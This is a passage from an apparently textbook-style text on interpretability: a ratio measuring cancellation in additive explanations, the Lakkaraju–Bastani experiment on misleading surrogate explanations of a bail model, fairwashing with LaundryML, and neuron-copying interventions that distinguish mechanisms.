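"Size" here means the root mean square over the stated inputs. The ratio is never below 1. If the average product of every pair of terms is zero or positive, the ratio is at most √R, so a higher ratio proves that some terms partly cancel. The three terms in the example have sizes 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and their sum has size 1, so the ratio is 2.8, well above √3 ≈ 1.7.

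This ratio is closely related to Beylkin and Mohlenkamp's condition number, which squares the sizes before adding them. The ratio is about 127 for the two-term approximation of x + y + z with ε = 0.01, which is an example of the diverging terms that can appear when no best fit exists.

In an additive explanation, each curve should average zero before the analyst computes the ratio, because otherwise moving a constant from one curve to another would change the result. Centering can mislead when the terms are products. Subtracting the average from each term in the approximation of x + y + z would remove the constant term and lower the ratio to 1, although the three curves would be just as hard to read as before.

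Even when the overall ratio is low, terms can cancel at particular inputs, so the ratio is also worth computing at single points, with absolute values in place of root mean squares. For the desert district in Liu and Hiabu's housing model, the absolute values of the stages add up to about three times the size of the final prediction, because later stages cancel much of the first.

The remedy for a high ratio depends on the terms. If two terms depend on the same single input, the analyst can merge them into one curve. For products, the analyst can penalize large coefficients or allow one more term.

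### Explanations chosen to mislead

When several surrogates fit equally well, whoever chooses which one to show may want the reader to reach a particular conclusion. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how much this choice can sway readers, using data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States.

Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then deliberately built a classifier that was untrustworthy by these standards, using race and gender but neither of the two desired features. It was 83 percent accurate. The classifier was itself a readable set of rules, so they could also show people how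 it really worked and measure how many trusted it.

The researchers fitted three surrogates to the classifier and randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the classifier or one of the surrogates. They warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Each student then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Earlier jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
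|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity barely differed among the surrogates, yet the law students' trust ranged from 10 to 88 percent. Their written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. With only about ten people in each group, the difference between 70 and 88 percent could easily be chance, but the gap between the lowest and highest figures is far too large for that. Judges might react differently from students evaluating a model built for the experiment.

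A surrogate can leave out race because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a limit on how much fidelity it loses by doing so. Suppose the best readable surrogate that may use race disagrees with the classifier on 1 percent of people, and some model without race disagrees with the classifier on 2 percent. The surrogate then disagrees with that model on at most 1 + 2 = 3 percent. If a readable surrogate that leaves out race can copy the model equally well, it also disagrees with the model on at most 3 percent, and therefore with the classifier on at most 3 + 2 = 5 percent.

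*Fairwashing* (2019), by Aïvodji and co-authors, studies surrogates that make an unfair model look fair. It defines "model rationalization" as finding a readable surrogate that scores better than the original model on some fairness measure. A company could show this surrogate to an auditor as evidence that its decisions are fair. The paper's algorithm, LaundryML, searches for such surrogates by enumerating readable models.

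A surrogate with high fidelity can still misstate the gap in approval rates between two groups when one group is small. Suppose a network approves 60 percent of the majority and 40 percent of a minority that makes up a tenth of applicants. A surrogate makes the same decisions, except that it approves an additional 20 percent of the minority. It therefore approves 60 percent of each group and shows no gap. It disagrees with the network on only 2 percent of all applicants, so its fidelity is 98 percent. In general, the error in the gap can be as large as the share of disagreements divided by the smaller group's share of the population.

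Balagopalan and colleagues' later result on approval gaps suggests a way to detect this, by measuring the surrogate's average error in each group. But this requires the network's decisions and each applicant's group, and an auditor who has both could calculate the network's approval rates directly, without any surrogate. An auditor who receives only the surrogate and its overall fidelity can't do either, and should assume that the surrogate's approval gap might be wrong by the full 20 points.

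Letting people ask their own questions may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six other participants a tool that produced explanations on request, for example for defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the low trust among students who saw the actual rules.

An auditor can check whether a model uses race directly by changing only the race in each record and running the model again. If any decision changes, the model uses race, whatever the surrogate shows. Even if no decision changes, the model may still be reconstructing race from other features, such as postcode.

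### What only the network's internals can settle

If two explanations give the same output for every input, running the network on more inputs can't show which one matches its mechanism. For example, the one-neuron and two-neuron layers for xy have identical outputs for all x and y, but the first uses the formula x·y and the second uses (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, with one neuron for each square. To tell which formula a network uses, we have to change something inside it.

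One such intervention runs the network on two inputs and copies a neuron's value from the second run into the first. If the first input is (1, 1) and the second is (3, 1), the normal outputs are 1 and 3. In the one-neuron layer, copying the neuron's value changes the first output from 1 to 3. In the two-neuron layer, the sum's term is 4 in the second run and the difference's term is 0 in the first, so copying the neuron for the sum gives 4 − 0 = 4. Copying the neuron for the difference gives 1 − 1 = 0. Each formula predicts the results for its own layer, and the results for the two layers differ.

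Deleting a neuron is a weaker test here. At (1, 1), the neuron for the difference is already zero, so deleting it changes nothing. Someone who tried only inputs with x = y would conclude that the layer doesn't use it. Small changes can also be informative, as in Zhong and colleagues' test that distinguishes the clock method from the pizza method.

An intervention can also fail to reveal a part that the network uses. If the network stores the same quantity in two places and takes the larger value, lowering one copy has no effect. The analyst would have to find both copies and change them together.

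Like partial dependence, copying values between runs can combine values that never occur together. In the two-neuron layer, a sum of 4 and a difference of 0 correspond to the input (2, 2), where the normal output is also 4. If (2, 2) occurs in the data, the intervention has put the layer into a state that real data produces. If it doesn't, the later layers of a larger network may respond in ways unrelated to how they handle real inputs. An analyst can reduce this risk by choosing pairs of runs whose combined values resemble those the network produces on real data.
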